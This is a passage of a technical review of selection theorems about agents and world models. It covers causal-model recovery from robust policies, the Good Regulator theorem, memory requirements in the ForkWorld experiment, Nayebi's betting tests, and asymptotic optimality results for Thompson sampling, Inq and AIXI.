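They describe the environment with a *causal Bayesian network*, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, together with the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. A *local intervention* changes a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, for example by fixing its value or by turning every "yes" into "no". A *mixture* applies one of several local interventions, each with a stated probability. The premise is that, under every such mixture, the policy's expected utility stays within δ of the best attainable.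 This includes mixtures that affect variables the policy can't observe.

Suppose a ship's captain decides each day whether to sail. The decision is good if the ship sails in calm weather or stays in port during a storm. Storms occur on 20 percent of all days and on 80 percent of days when the barometer needle is low. These frequencies are consistent with storms making the needle fall or with a low needle causing storms.

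Now someone tells the captain that the needle is stuck at "low". A captain who thinks that needles cause storms stays in port, while one who knows that they don't relies on the usual 20 percent chance of a storm and sails. The response to a described intervention reveals a causal relationship that passive record-keeping could not establish.

An observer can also work out the 20 percent chance of a storm from the captain's choices. Suppose that, with the needle still stuck, some outside force creates a storm with probability m and otherwise leaves the weather alone. The probability of a storm is now 0.2(1 − m) + m, which reaches one half at m = 0.375. A captain who always makes the best decision switches from sailing to staying in port at that value. An observer who sees the switch but doesn't know the natural storm rate r can solve r(1 − m) + m = 0.5 and get r = 0.2. The proof in the paper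 uses many such switch points to recover the network.

For optimal policies, Richens and Everitt recover the diagram and the probabilities exactly, for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the utility. For policies with a small regret, the errors grow in proportion to δ, and some weak causal links may be undetectable. The theorem requires that the best decision depend on how the environment behaves. It holds for "almost all" environments, except finely tuned ones, such as those where a variable affects the spread of the utility but not its average. A policy that does equally well without the description also meets the premise, since it could receive the description and ignore it.

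This premise requires information that a policy for varied goals doesn't need. Richens and colleagues point out that transition probabilities generally don't determine which of two variables at the same moment causes the other. If the state includes both the needle and the weather, the probabilities of each combination at the next step are enough to plan for any goal, but they don't determine which causes the other. The captain needs to know that only when someone interferes with one of them.

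The premise is also very hard to satisfy, because few real systems receive an accurate description of every change in their environment, and fewer still respond well to every possible change. Richens and Everitt expect that policies robust to fewer changes would reveal a less complete model.

### When decisions affect the environment

The captain's decision doesn't affect the weather, and Richens and Everitt assume more generally that a decision can't influence the utility by changing the environment. Prediction tasks such as classification satisfy this assumption, but most of what people call agency doesn't, because an agent typically gets what it wants by changing its environment. Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to hold without the assumption, which they said mainly simplifies the proofs.

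*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that agents robust to distribution shifts learn a causal model of their environment even when their decisions affect the utility through that environment (mediation), as when a factory robot moves parts around to assemble a product. The paper recovers the causal model by querying optimal policies, and also applies this method to sequential decisions in environments with hidden states.

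*Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), a shorter paper by the same authors, describes an algorithm for this purpose. The user must already know the utility function and which variables are directly connected to the decision. The algorithm doesn't recover the probabilities of the variables that the decision directly affects. In the paper's single-agent example, the decision affects X, X affects Y, and the utility depends on the decision and Y. The algorithm recovers how Y depends on X, but not how X depends on the decision. An agent planning its actions would need this missing part most, because it describes their immediate effects.

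### A planner that never learns

Both Richens theorems conclude that an agent "must have learned" a model of its environment. This conclusion is about the information in a finished policy, not about an ability to learn. Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that any question that can be answered from the model can also be answered from the policy. They also exclude retraining after a change, so the policy can use only what it already contains and the description it receives.

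Whether a policy satisfies these premises doesn't depend on how it got its information about the environment. Suppose a programmer writes the true transition probabilities, or the true causal network, into a planner, which then calculates and takes the best action for each goal or described change. The planner satisfies the corresponding premise with zero regret without having learned anything.

This planner may keep failing if someone moves it to an unfamiliar world. Suppose the robot's built-in value of p is 0.3, but it is in the building where p is 0.7. Given the goal with k = 25, it steps left and almost certainly fails. It does the same on every later run, because nothing it observes changes its model. The causal planner can handle any local change that someone describes to it accurately, but it has the same problem when no one describes the change.

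The built-in planner is still agent-like in that it has a world model, plans with it, and accepts a wide range of goals, which is what Wentworth wanted from a search process, but it lacks the updating that Altair's hypothesis requires. A system can satisfy these premises perfectly without updating its model, so no theorem that assumes only these premises can show that a system does update it.

### Is a recoverable model part of the system?

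A more basic objection is that these theorems show only that an outside observer can reconstruct the environment's dynamics from the system's choices. They don't show that the system contains a world model as a separate component, which is what Wentworth asked for.

A lookup table for the 20-state environment illustrates the objection. The environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 50 attempts, k can take 51 values, from 0 to 50, so a table of 102,000 rows can store the best first action for every either-or goal that the recovery procedure uses. After the first action, the policy only has to keep returning to the right state, and another 400 rows are enough for that, one for each pair of current state and destination. The two tables perform optimally on all these goals, so the procedure recovers an accurate model from them even though nothing in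 them predicts an outcome or compares two plans.

The tables contain the information, because for each transition, the row where the stored action switches from one option to the other marks the value of p. But the policy never uses these rows to predict anything.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model in any specific way, such as for planning. They also argue that the observer isn't inventing the model. Representation theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, can assign beliefs and a utility function to an agent from its behavior, possibly even to an agent that acts purely at random, but they don't establish whether the beliefs are true. The new procedure recovers the environment's actual transition probabilities, and the policy is its only source of information about them.

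Interpretability researchers also count a neural network as having a world model when they can recover one from it, usually by training a second system to map the network's internal activity to features of the world. This can leave it unclear how much of the model is in the network and how much is in the second system. Richens and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using one fixed procedure for all policies. They add that the network's activations must also encode the model, because the policy is a function of those activations.

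This reply convincingly shows that a system highly competent at these goals must contain information that corresponds to the environment's dynamics, which the premises about fixed tasks and growing environments did not establish. The reply doesn't answer Wentworth, and Richens and colleagues don't claim that it does.

The theorem's full premise might support a stronger conclusion than the proof draws. The proof uses only a few goals for each transition, so a modest table can meet its requirements. But the premise covers every goal up to depth n, and Cifuentes notes that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with n. A table with a row for each goal would soon be impossibly large, whereas 2,000 probabilities and a planning algorithm take little space. Combined with Altair's limit on policy length, the full premise would exclude such a table but allow the planner. It might also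 allow Flint's system that adjusts one plan against many sampled world models, since its program could be just as short. Excluding that system would also require a limit on computation.

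## Policies that must find out which environment they are in

A premise can rule out a planner with a built-in model by specifying that the system receives some information only once it is running. John Wentworth's repair of the Good Regulator theorem does this in a simple setting, where a system must store evidence before receiving the information that determines how that evidence will be used.

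### Storing information before the task is known

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it regulates, that is, have the same structure as it. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that their proof shows only that an optimal regulator without unnecessary randomness always responds to the same system state in the same way. The regulator observes that state directly, and it is optimal if it makes some outcome as predictable as possible. A regulator that just copied the state to its output would count as a "model".

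In Wentworth's version, information arrives in two rounds. Suppose a visitor is in one of two buildings, where pressing a button turns on a light with probability 0.3 in one and 0.7 in the other. The visitor watches 20 presses, writes a note, forgets everything else, and only then learns the task. If the task is always to name the building, the note needs to distinguish only two cases, "probably 0.3" and "probably 0.7". But suppose the task is to accept or refuse a bet on the 0.7 building, at odds the visitor doesn't know when writing the note. The best decision then depends on exactly how probable that building is, which depends on how many times the light came on. The note must record that number, from 0 to 20, but not the order of the results, so 21 different notes are enough for about a million possible sequences.

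The general theorem has four conditions. The regulator's decisions must be optimal, evidence must arrive before the task does, and the regulator must store as little information as optimal decisions allow. The possible tasks must also be varied enough. Call the probabilities of the system's hidden states, given evidence x, the *posterior* P(S | x). Whenever two posteriors differ, at least one task must call for different decisions. Under these conditions, the stored information M satisfies

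M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S | x) = P(S | x′).

Two pieces of evidence that lead to the same posterior call for the same decisions in every task, so storing the difference between them would waste space. When the posteriors differ, some task calls for different decisions, and a regulator that stored the same information for both would get one of them wrong. Wentworth assumes a unique optimal strategy to keep the proof short. He wasn't sure whether a simpler result for regulators with imperfect knowledge also held when the aim was to minimize entropy, as in the original theorem. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved a version for that case.

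The correspondence with the posterior depends on the requirement of minimal storage, since without it the visitor could keep a record of all 20 presses. The correspondence is also quite abstract. The 21 notes could be 21 colors, and an observer would have to watch how the visitor bets with each color to learn what probability it represents. The visitor could choose those bets from a table with a row for each combination of color and odds.

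### Removing the domain index

The visitor doesn't have to act while gathering evidence. Standard theory already shows that a policy can act optimally by tracking the probabilities of the hidden possibilities. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) ask what a policy *must* remember to act well in several environments, or domains, without a domain index. They don't require the policy to be exactly optimal or to store as little as possible.

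The domain is hidden and stays the same throughout each episode. The policy observes the current state and receives a goal. Its memory is some function of the history, and its action probabilities depend only on the memory and the goal. The benchmark for regret is again the best policy that knows the domain from the start.

Two domains can have different dynamics without requiring different memories, since the same actions may work well in both. The theorem therefore assumes that the two domains share a *bottleneck*, a state s† with two properties for some goal:

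- In each domain, every policy with close to the best attainable reward is in s† at a particular time t with probability at least ρ. The time may differ between the domains.
- The sets of good actions at s† in the two domains have no action in common. In each domain, a good action is worth at least Δ more expected reward than any other action.

Future rewards count for less, by a factor γ per step. If a policy's regret is at most ε in both domains σ and τ, then the total variation distance between its memory distributions at the bottleneck satisfies

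TV ≥ 1 − η_σ − η_τ, where η_σ = ε / (ργᵗΔ),

with t the bottleneck time in σ, and likewise for τ. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

The proof has three steps.

1. Suppose that in domain σ, the policy takes a bad action with probability b when it reaches the bottleneck. Switching to good actions there, and continuing optimally, would gain at least ργᵗΔb. Since the total regret is at most ε, b can be at most η_σ.
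2. The policy therefore takes an action that is good in σ with probability at least 1 − η_σ when it is in σ. In τ those same actions are bad, so it takes them with probability at most η_τ.
3. The goal is the same in both domains and the action depends only on the goal and the memory. The difference in action probabilities must therefore come from a difference in memory that is at least as large.

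For example, let ρ = 0.9, γᵗ = 0.95, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1. Each η is then 0.1/0.855, or about 0.117, so the memory distributions differ by at least about 0.77. If the two domains were equally likely, an observer who read the memory perfectly could identify the correct domain at least 88 percent of the time.

The theorem quantifies the point that a policy without an index must have different memories in environments that call for different actions. It applies to any kind of memory, Bayesian or not. The required difference can be very small in content, because a single bit is enough to bring the distance to 1. The requirement that both domains lead to the same state matters because an agent that could leave a chalk mark on the wall might find its way without any internal memory.

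### Decoding the dynamics takes another assumption

A bit that distinguishes two domains doesn't describe what actions do in either of them. Yamin and colleagues therefore add *probe goals*, which depend only on the next state. If a probe gives a reward of 1 for reaching a certain cell, the value of an action under that probe is the probability that the action leads there.

They call memory *value-sufficient* if some function of the memory, the probe and the action predicts all these values to within ε_val after every history that can occur in any domain. A decoder can then compute next-state probabilities from the memory and an action, with error at most 2(ε_val + ε_span). Here ε_span measures the mismatch between the probes and the next-state properties to be predicted.

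If two histories lead to the same memory, any prediction from that memory is the same for both. The prediction is within ε_val of both true values, so the true values differ by at most 2ε_val. The decoder can pick one history for each memory and return the true probabilities that apply after that history.

The value-sufficiency assumption is close to the conclusion, because if there is a probe for every possible next state, the predicted values are already estimates of the transition probabilities. The theorem also doesn't derive value-sufficiency from good performance. A policy could do perfectly on its original goals with a memory that doesn't support these predictions, so good performance requires the memory to distinguish between domains but not to encode their dynamics.

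### ForkWorld

Yamin and colleagues tested both theorems in ForkWorld, a small grid where a corridor of four cells ends at a fork. The fork's upper and lower arms are each three cells long and lead to separate endpoints. In the "normal" domain, the up and down actions work as labelled, and in the "swapped" domain they are reversed. The agent knows which endpoint it should reach but not which domain it is in. It gets 1 for reaching the correct endpoint and 0 for the wrong one, and loses 0.01 per step. An episode lasts at most 50 steps.

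The experiment compared six kinds of agent, with 5,000 training episodes and eight random seeds for each. Some were memoryless networks, one received the last three observations and the actions between them, and others were recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next. Two "oracle" agents received the domain as an input.

To test whether an agent's memory encoded the domain, the experimenters ran each trained agent 200 times for every combination of goal and domain. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the domain from the network's activity at the fork. They also trained a decoder to predict the next cell from that activity and the agent's action.

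| Agent | Success rate | Probe accuracy after the first visit | Decoder error at the fork (error when ignoring memory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.28) |
| Last three observations | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 (0.47) |
| Recurrent, states only | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 (0.46) |
| Recurrent, states and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 (0.48) |
| Memoryless, told the domain | 1.00 | – | 0.00 (0.50) |
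| Recurrent, told the domain | 0.78 | – | 0.00 (0.52) |

On the first visit to the fork, probe accuracy was 0.48, no better than guessing, for all four agents that weren't told the domain. After the agents had entered an arm and come back, the probe identified the domain almost perfectly for the three with memory.

The success rates are harder to interpret. The recurrent network that was given the domain did no better than the one that had to infer it, so the recurrent agents' failures probably reflect difficulties in training. The memoryless agent scored below the 50 percent it could have reached by always making the same guess. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to contradictory training signals, which left it hesitating at the fork or going back into the corridor.

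They also state that no memoryless agent can exceed 50 percent. This is true of deterministic policies, but a randomized policy can do better. Suppose the goal is the upper end. The policy always presses "down" below the fork, and chooses "up" or "down" with equal probability at the fork and above it. In the swapped domain, pressing "down" below the fork moves the agent back up, so it can't reach the wrong end, and it reaches the right one in time in about 97 percent of episodes. In the normal domain it succeeds in about 25 percent, for an average of 61 percent. Without a time limit, the policy could press "up" 99 percent of the time where it had chosen with equal probability. It would then succeed more than 97 percent of the time in the normal domain and would always succeed eventually in the swapped one. A premise that asks only for eventual success therefore doesn't require memory here,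 since memory is necessary only when delay is penalized.

Few of the 800 probe runs per network are distinct. The starting cell, the movements and the trained agents' choices are all deterministic, so the 200 runs for each combination are copies of one another. The classifier had to separate only a handful of activity patterns, and its held-out test data contained no new situations. The results show that the memories differ once there is evidence, but not that the networks encode the domain in a way that would carry over to unfamiliar situations.

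The decoder errors need a different baseline. An ideal agent guesses at the fork and corrects itself if it was wrong, so it makes one unpredictable move there in every run and a predictable correction in half of the runs. Even a perfect decoder would get half of the unpredictable moves wrong, which is a third of all moves at the fork. This matches the decoder error of 0.33 for the agent with three observations. The recurrent agents' lower errors might therefore mean only that they spent more time at the fork, where their later moves were easier to predict.

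### The first visit comes too early

Yamin and colleagues designed ForkWorld to satisfy the bottleneck assumption, but it does so only for the first visit to the fork. The assumption requires every nearly optimal policy to be at the fork at a particular time, including the one that happens to press the right button from the start. That policy reaches the fork after three steps and never returns.

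After three steps to the right, however, the history is the same in both domains. Any policy's memory therefore has the same distribution in both, so the total variation distance is zero. The theorem implies a positive distance for every policy whose regret is below ½ργᵗΔ in both domains, so no such policy exists.

With γ = 0.99, an agent that goes straight to the correct end earns about 0.892. One wrong press at the fork adds two steps and lowers the total to about 0.855, a loss of 0.038. Without evidence, a policy can guarantee no better in both domains than tossing a coin, which loses about 0.019 on average. That exceeds the threshold, which is at most 0.0095. The threshold is this low because Δ must separate the right button from every other action, including waiting, and waiting for one step at the fork loses only about 0.02.

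The paper presents the later visits, where probe accuracies are near 1, as satisfying the theorem's condition. But the bottleneck assumption fails on those visits, so the theorem doesn't predict the separation. The separation is real, but it has a simpler explanation. An agent that has come back from the wrong arm must now press a different button in the same cell, so its memory must have changed since the first visit.

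The assumption of value-sufficiency also fails at the first visit. If a probe gives a reward of +1 for landing above the fork and −1 for landing below it, pressing "up" has value +1 in one domain and −1 in the other. The memory is the same in both domains, so the prediction is too, and it must be off by at least 1 in one of them. The decoder theorem then allows an error of 2, the largest possible.

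A small change to ForkWorld would make the first theorem informative about it. Suppose that a door in front of the fork opens only at step 10, and that a side room lets the agent try the buttons while it waits. Once through the door, the agent can neither wait nor turn back. An agent that already knows the domain also has to wait for the door, so an agent that tests the buttons loses no time by comparison. A policy can then have zero regret in both domains, and the theorem implies that such a policy has memories that don't overlap at all.

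Giving the agent time to learn isn't enough if learning delays it relative to an informed policy. Without the door, an agent that pauses to test the buttons reaches the fork later than one that already knows the domain. If the tolerated regret is large enough to allow the pause, nearly optimal policies no longer share an arrival time, and the assumption fails again. So a premise about adaptive competence must specify how much regret the agent may incur while learning. It can let the agent gather evidence without penalty before the first important decision, assume a run long enough that early mistakes matter little, or compare the policy only with others that have the same evidence.

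### Bets judged by the available evidence

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) takes the last of these approaches. The environment has hidden states, each with a fixed probability of being the starting state. A *test* is a sequence of future actions and a set of possible observations. Given the history so far, the observations that follow those actions will fall in the set with some probability p. The agent bets on whether they will, and then the actions are carried out. The bet does not affect the environment.

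The best possible success rate is p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, and p depends only on what the history reveals. An agent without evidence therefore isn't penalized for its ignorance. Let m = |p − ½| be the test's margin, and let w be the probability that the agent takes the worse side. Its normalized regret, the fraction by which it falls short of the best success rate, is

δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

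If p = 0.8, for instance, the best success rate is 0.8. An agent that always bets the wrong way has a success rate of 0.2, for a regret of 0.75. Low regret therefore limits how often the agent can bet the wrong way, except when p is close to 0.5.

The memory theorem applies this to pairs of histories that end in the same observation. Suppose some test has p of at least ½ + μ after one history and at most ½ − μ after the other. If the agent's memory is the same in both cases, it bets the same way, and any probability that it puts on one side is wrong for one of the histories. Averaged over the two, it takes the wrong side half the time. Let q be the share of sampled pairs and tests where the memory merges histories that call for opposite bets in this way. The average regret is then at least

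q · c/2, where c = 4μ / (1 + 2μ).

With μ = 0.3, c/2 is 0.375, so an agent with an average regret of 0.03 can make this kind of error on at most 8 percent of the sampled pairs and tests.

This theorem fits ForkWorld better. If both domains are equally likely, the test "press up and land above the fork" has p = ½ on the first visit, so the theorem requires nothing of the agent's memory there. Once the agent has entered an arm and come back, p is 0 or 1, depending on the domain. An agent whose memory didn't distinguish the two cases would lose half of its bets. ForkWorld's agents choose moves instead of placing bets, but the theorem requires memory to separate the domains on the same visits where the probes found that it did.

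Nayebi assumes low regret only on average, whereas the bottleneck theorem assumes it for every goal in every domain. Nayebi's premise is therefore easier to satisfy, but the conclusion depends on what the evaluation samples. As Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish histories that its tasks never test.

### Regimes, modules and matching memories

Several corollaries apply the same inequality to more structured sets of tests. One concerns hidden *regimes*. Suppose eating a berry is usually safe in the dry season and usually harmful in the wet season, and the agent can't observe the season directly. If its average regret is low, its memory must usually differ between the seasons when the berry test comes up with enough evidence to justify opposite bets. The share of cases where it fails to differ is at most 2/c times the average regret.

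Nayebi interprets this as pressure toward persistent variables that influence many decisions at once, rather like emotions, but makes no claim about subjective experience. The inequality supports a weaker conclusion, because it is the memory theorem with season labels added and compares memories after pairs of histories. It does not require a single variable to represent the season in every task, or to keep doing so between tests.

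Another corollary divides the tests into blocks, such as tests about weather and tests about machines. An agent with low enough average regret must keep the necessary distinctions within each block, though the guarantee is weaker for blocks that come up rarely. Nayebi calls this "informational modularity". A single undivided record of everything that happened would also keep those distinctions, so the corollary doesn't establish the separate parts with narrow interfaces that Wentworth wants from an agent-like architecture.

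The last corollary adds the assumption that agents store only the distinctions that matter for confident bets. If two such agents' regret goes to zero on the same evaluation, their memories match up to relabelling. The assumption is needed because low regret sets only a minimum on what an agent remembers. Minimal storage plays the same role in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*.

### From sides to probabilities

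An agent can bet perfectly without needing or revealing the exact probabilities. In Nayebi's counterexample, an environment shows 0 forever with probability r and otherwise shows 1 forever. The best side of every bet is the same when r is 0.6 as when r is 0.9.

The remedy is to vary the stakes by having the agent choose between winning if the event happens and entering a lottery that it wins with a known probability λ. The agent makes this choice for K evenly spaced values of λ, and the average probability with which it prefers the event estimates p. The mean squared error of the estimate is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the average regret. With ten values, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05 if there is no regret and at most 0.15 if the average regret is 0.01. Varying the odds likewise meant that the visitor with the note had to distinguish 21 cases instead of two.

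Here an agent can perform well only if its memory carries predictions, because the tasks now require the agent to make them. Yamin and colleagues had to assume that the memory carried predictions. By also assuming that an agent can calculate predictions one step further ahead as a linear function of its current ones, Nayebi recovers the matrices that perform this calculation for each action and observation.

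The same lemma extends the result of Richens and colleagues for fully observed environments. It allows random choices and replaces their worst-case failure rate with average regret, so a few complete failures no longer make the guarantee useless. The average error in the recovered transition probabilities is at most the sum of two terms, one that shrinks as 1/√n with goal depth n and one proportional to the average regret. Deeper goals don't reduce the second term, because an agent can do well on average while being badly wrong about a few transitions.

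Even exact transition probabilities don't always determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a hidden coin determines whether a light comes on. In one world the agent's button does nothing, and in another it reverses the result. The light comes on half the time in both worlds, whether or not the agent presses the button. But if the light comes on when the agent hasn't pressed the button, pressing it would have made no difference in the first world and would have kept the light off in the second. As Nayebi notes, recovering such counterfactuals also requires a model of the hidden coin.

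### Memory without planning

None of these tasks requires a plan. Each of Nayebi's tests fixes the actions in advance, so the agent only predicts whether they will have a certain result. The bottleneck theorem concerns choosing an action in a single state. Neither proof limits how the system gets from its memory to that choice.

A simple policy solves ForkWorld. The agent walks to the fork and presses the button labelled with the direction of its goal. If that moves it the wrong way, it uses the other button from then on. It always reaches the correct end, at most two steps late, and its only memory is one bit recording which button works. A small table indexed by position, goal and that bit can supply every action. After the first press, the bit identifies the domain perfectly, but the agent never compares the predicted outcomes of two actions. A planner with a fixed model of the normal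 domain does compare them, yet it walks to the wrong end whenever the buttons are swapped.

For harder tasks, a system could record its entire history and look up each bet in a table with a row for every history and test. A full recording never merges two histories, so it satisfies the memory theorem for any finite set of tests. Wentworth's minimal-storage condition would exclude the recording but still allow the table, because it limits only what the system carries forward from the evidence.

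## Asymptotic optimality: learning to act optimally in the limit

The one-bit rule solves ForkWorld because its designer knew there were only two possible domains. *General reinforcement learning*, a branch of theory that makes very few assumptions about the environment, usually covers all computable environments, meaning those a computer program could simulate. No policy can do well in all of them from the start, so the usual premise is that performance approaches the optimum over time.

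### Three versions of the criterion

Let V_t(π, e) be the reward that policy π can expect in environment e from step t onward, given everything that has happened before t. Each reward r_k lies between 0 and 1 and has a weight γ_k, and dividing by the sum of the remaining weights keeps V_t between 0 and 1 as well:

V_t(π, e) = E[γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + … | history] / (γ_t + γ_{t+1} + …).

Under geometric discounting, each step has a fixed fraction of the weight of the step before, such as 0.9. The gap D_t is the highest value that any policy could attain from the same history, minus V_t(π, e). A policy is asymptotically optimal if the gap vanishes in every environment of the class, in one of these senses:

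- *Strong*: D_t → 0 with probability 1.
- *Weak*: (D_1 + … + D_n)/n → 0 with probability 1.
- *In mean*: the expected value of D_t → 0.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defined the strong and weak versions of asymptotic optimality. The weak version allows infinitely many serious mistakes if the fraction of time steps they occupy goes to zero. The in-mean version also allows infinitely many, as long as the probability of making one at step t goes to zero. The strong version implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other.

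On the two-armed gambling machine with endless pulls, the tally rule satisfies all three because it eventually settles on the better arm. The crude learner fails all three because in some runs it settles on the wrong arm, and its gap then stays at 0.4 forever.

Both values in D_t start from the current history, however bad that history is. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) gives the example of an agent that destroys itself on the first step and gets no reward from then on. This agent is asymptotically optimal because no policy could do better from that position.

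### What deterministic policies cannot do

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments, for any computable discounting. Suppose that "up" always gives a reward of ½, "down" gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Starting three downs in a row then puts the policy's value at least 0.13 below the optimal value. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy can do this only finitely many times, so after some step T it never does so again.

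A second environment is identical up to T. After T, the third down in a row gives a reward of 1, and so does every later down. Going down repeatedly from any point after T has a value of 0.81, but the policy never goes down enough times in a row to get this reward, and its value never exceeds 0.5. The gap never falls below 0.31, so the policy isn't strongly optimal there.

Weak optimality is possible under geometric discounting. Lattimore and Hutter's policy goes through a fixed list of environments and acts optimally for the first one consistent with its history. At step t, it has a 1/t chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log t steps. These bursts take up only around a hundred of its first million steps, but they get longer without limit, so each late burst has a fixed chance of matching the best course of action for as long as the discounted rewards matter. If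 the policy keeps losing reward by acting on its current choice of environment, some burst will eventually produce observations that rule that environment out.

If the agent becomes more far-sighted with age, even weak optimality can be impossible. With weights γ_k = 1/(k(k+1)), half of the remaining weight at step t lies beyond step 2t. Finding a hidden reward may then require exploring from step t to step 2t, and if a policy explores for that long infinitely often, its average gap doesn't vanish.

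No computable deterministic policy can be weakly optimal in the whole class either. For any such policy, there is a computable environment that computes the policy's action at every step and gives a reward of 1 only for a different action. The policy therefore always gets 0, although it could have got 1 at any step. Cohen and colleagues note that a simple modification extends the argument to computable policies that use random numbers. Since real systems run computable policies, a selection theorem that applies to them would have to use a smaller class of environments. Lattimore and Hutter suggest a large class of finite-state environments, in which a computer with a random number generator could run their policy.

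### Thompson sampling

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, studied a policy that explores by acting on guesses. It starts with a prior that gives each environment in a countable class, possibly with random outcomes, some positive probability. It then repeats a simple cycle:

1. Update the probabilities on the history so far, and draw one environment at random from them.
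2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one *effective horizon*, a stretch long enough to include nearly all of the discount weight.
3. Draw again.

They proved that this policy is asymptotically optimal in mean. The true environment e never loses all its probability, and neither do some of its rivals. Each of these keeps a chance of being the next draw, so the best policy for each remains something that the agent might do. A Bayesian learner's predictions about the results of its own behavior become accurate over time. A typical draw f must therefore come to agree with e about the results of both π_e, the best policy for e, and π_f, the best policy for f. This gives

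V(π_e, e) ≈ V(π_e, f) ≤ V(π_f, f) ≈ V(π_f, e).

The inequality holds because π_f is the best policy for f. So π_f earns almost as much in the true environment as the best policy there, even if f is not that environment.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains intuitively how the agent discards wrong guesses about its environment. If a drawn environment overestimates the true reward, the agent gets less reward than predicted when it follows that environment's best policy, which is evidence against the environment. If an environment underestimates the reward, the agent finds this out while following the best policy for a better draw, because it gets more reward than the underestimate.

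Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal, because it acts on each sampled environment for a whole horizon. In a counterexample by Leike and colleagues, staying put gives a reward of ½ per step, and a two-step detour leads to a better reward only if the way has been unlocked, which may happen at any time or never. If the way is never unlocked, the agent still makes the detour infinitely often. It should turn back after the first step, but it continues because reaching the better reward in the sampled environment takes a second step. With a discount factor of 0.9, this leaves the policy's value at least 0.045 below optimal each time. Leike and colleagues left open whether the policy is weakly optimal, though Cohen and colleagues later describe it as such.

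### A strongly optimal agent

In 2016 it was unknown whether a randomized policy could be strongly optimal. Cohen and colleagues answered the question with an agent called Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner). Most of the time, Inq takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. Occasionally it takes a step of an *expedition*, a plan for the next m steps that maximizes the expected change in its beliefs. The probability of taking that step is proportional to the expected information gain, up to a limit of 1/(m²(m + 1)).

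Inq's prior has finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount of information to gain, and the probability of exploring goes to zero. By then even the most informative expedition would yield almost no new information, so Inq's predictions are nearly correct for every course of action over any fixed number of steps. The action that looks best is then nearly the best. The proof requires that the agent not become more and more far-sighted, a condition that geometric discounting satisfies.

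This is consistent with Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility result, which covers only deterministic policies. Their proof relies on a fixed step T after which the policy never again tries three downs in a row. A random policy could instead go down at step t with probability t^(−1/3), deciding afresh at each step. The expected loss from exploring then goes to zero, and so does the gap. But the chance of three downs in a row is about 1/t, and these chances sum to infinity, so with probability 1 the policy tries three downs in a row infinitely often. Inq also decides afresh at each step of an expedition, which avoids the loss caused by commitment in Thompson sampling. The argument about predictable policies implies that Inq isn't computable for the full class.

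### Why a Bayesian planner can fail

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the standard formal model of a Bayesian planning agent. It has a prior over computable environments, updates it on each observation, and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. It therefore has all three parts in Altair's hypothesis, with the reward representing what is valued. Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments.

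*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows how this can happen with a simpler Bayesian agent. One action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability ½ to the possibility that the second action never gives a reward, and spreads the rest over the possible values of i, with later values less likely. The discount factor is 0.9.

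Testing the second action at step 0 is worthwhile, since a single test raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But suppose the agent tests it at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it will ever pay is now 1/103. Testing again is worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than the 0.5 from never testing again. Waiting doesn't help, because the agent gets no new evidence while it waits. If the second action starts to pay at step 200, the agent goes on earning ½ when it could earn 1. Its gap stays at ½ forever, and it fails all three versions of the criterion.

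A much simpler policy also satisfies weak asymptotic optimality in these environments. It tries the second action at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and sticks with it once it yields a reward, without using probabilities or planning. For this small class, using weak asymptotic optimality as the performance filter in Altair's procedure would therefore discard the Bayesian planner and keep the simpler policy.

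A bad prior can do more damage. Leike and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Leike and Hutter that, under a suitably chosen prior, a Bayesian agent will follow almost any policy that yields some reward, however poor the policy is. For example, suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 per step, an agent's current routine yields 0.1 per step, and its prior assigns probability 0.95 to getting zero reward forever after any departure from the routine. The agent then expects at most 0.05 per step from departing, so it never departs and never gets the evidence that would correct its prior.

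AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition, so these failures don't count against it by that standard. Asymptotic optimality doesn't weight environments by a prior, so an environment in which one more test would increase reward counts as much as any other, however improbable it is. Some agents with Altair's structure do meet the criterion. Inq has the same kind of model and planner as AIXI, but also has a reason to explore that doesn't depend on reward.

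### Memory without limit, but not necessarily a planner

An endless run rules out finite lookup tables even if we don't limit their length. The history eventually becomes longer than every row, and from then on the table can only return its default action. It therefore fails in any class where no single action is always good enough.

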